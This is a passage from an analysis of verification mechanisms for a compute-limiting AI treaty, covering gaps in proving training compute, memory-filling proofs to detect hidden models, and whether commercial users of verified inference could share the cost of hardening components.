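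The largest gap is that no standard component proves the treaty's central claim, that a state's training run stayed below a threshold. *AViD Workshop 2026* treats evidence about the amount of compute used in training as a subject for future research. SHA-256 can show that nobody altered a register of chip-hours, and a signature can show which device reported them. Neither shows that the register lists every chip, so every hash and signature would still be valid if a state left out a tenth of its chips.

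One proposal from the workshop would adapt an existing technique for proving that a computer has erased its memory. In a simple version, the verifier fills an idle chip's memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model, and then asks questions that the chip can answer quickly only if it still holds all of that data. But the verifier has to be sure that the chip has no extra memory and isn't getting answers from another machine, and hardware engineers would have to settle both points.

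### Sharing the new parts with commercial users

Some new components could attract scrutiny if other people also needed them. The workshop's organisers think that proving which version of a model is running is technically feasible and commercially useful. Customers and auditors want to know that they are getting the model that evaluators tested, and developers want to detect tampering by their own staff. A treaty protocol could use the same commitments, proofs of matrix multiplication and code.

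If commercial interest raised the work on a shared component from 100 to 2,000 hours a year, the expected time to find a flaw in the worked example would fall from ten years to six months. An increase that large may be optimistic, because proofs of inference still have few customers. Blockchain users may be a more dependable source of interest, since they already pay for faster and safer proofs of hashing.

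The objection is that companies worry about weaker opponents than states. Anchuri and colleagues expect penalties to deter a dishonest provider. Suppose a provider saves one cent by falsifying an answer and faces a $1 million fine if caught. Even if customers audit one answer in 1,000 and each audit has a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching a false answer, the expected fine is 24 cents, so the provider has no reason to cheat. But a state that had to falsify 100 audited answers to hide a training run would escape detection about 98 percent of the time, and it might accept the remaining risk.

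Commercial users also care about different failures. A customer who receives correct answers may not mind if the provider computed them with half the work, but such a shortcut would defeat compute accounting. Attackers working for customers would have little reason to look for one, and a provider that discovered one might keep it as a trade secret. Unlike a rival state, many companies can also trust a chip's manufacturer.

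Sharing therefore works best for parts that do the same job in both settings, such as a commitment that must not open to two different values. Governments would still have to pay people to attack the rounding tolerance, the method of counting computation and the search for undeclared chips. They would also need to test the shared parts with the treaty's parameters, because a company competing on price will be tempted to use as few checks as its customers will accept.
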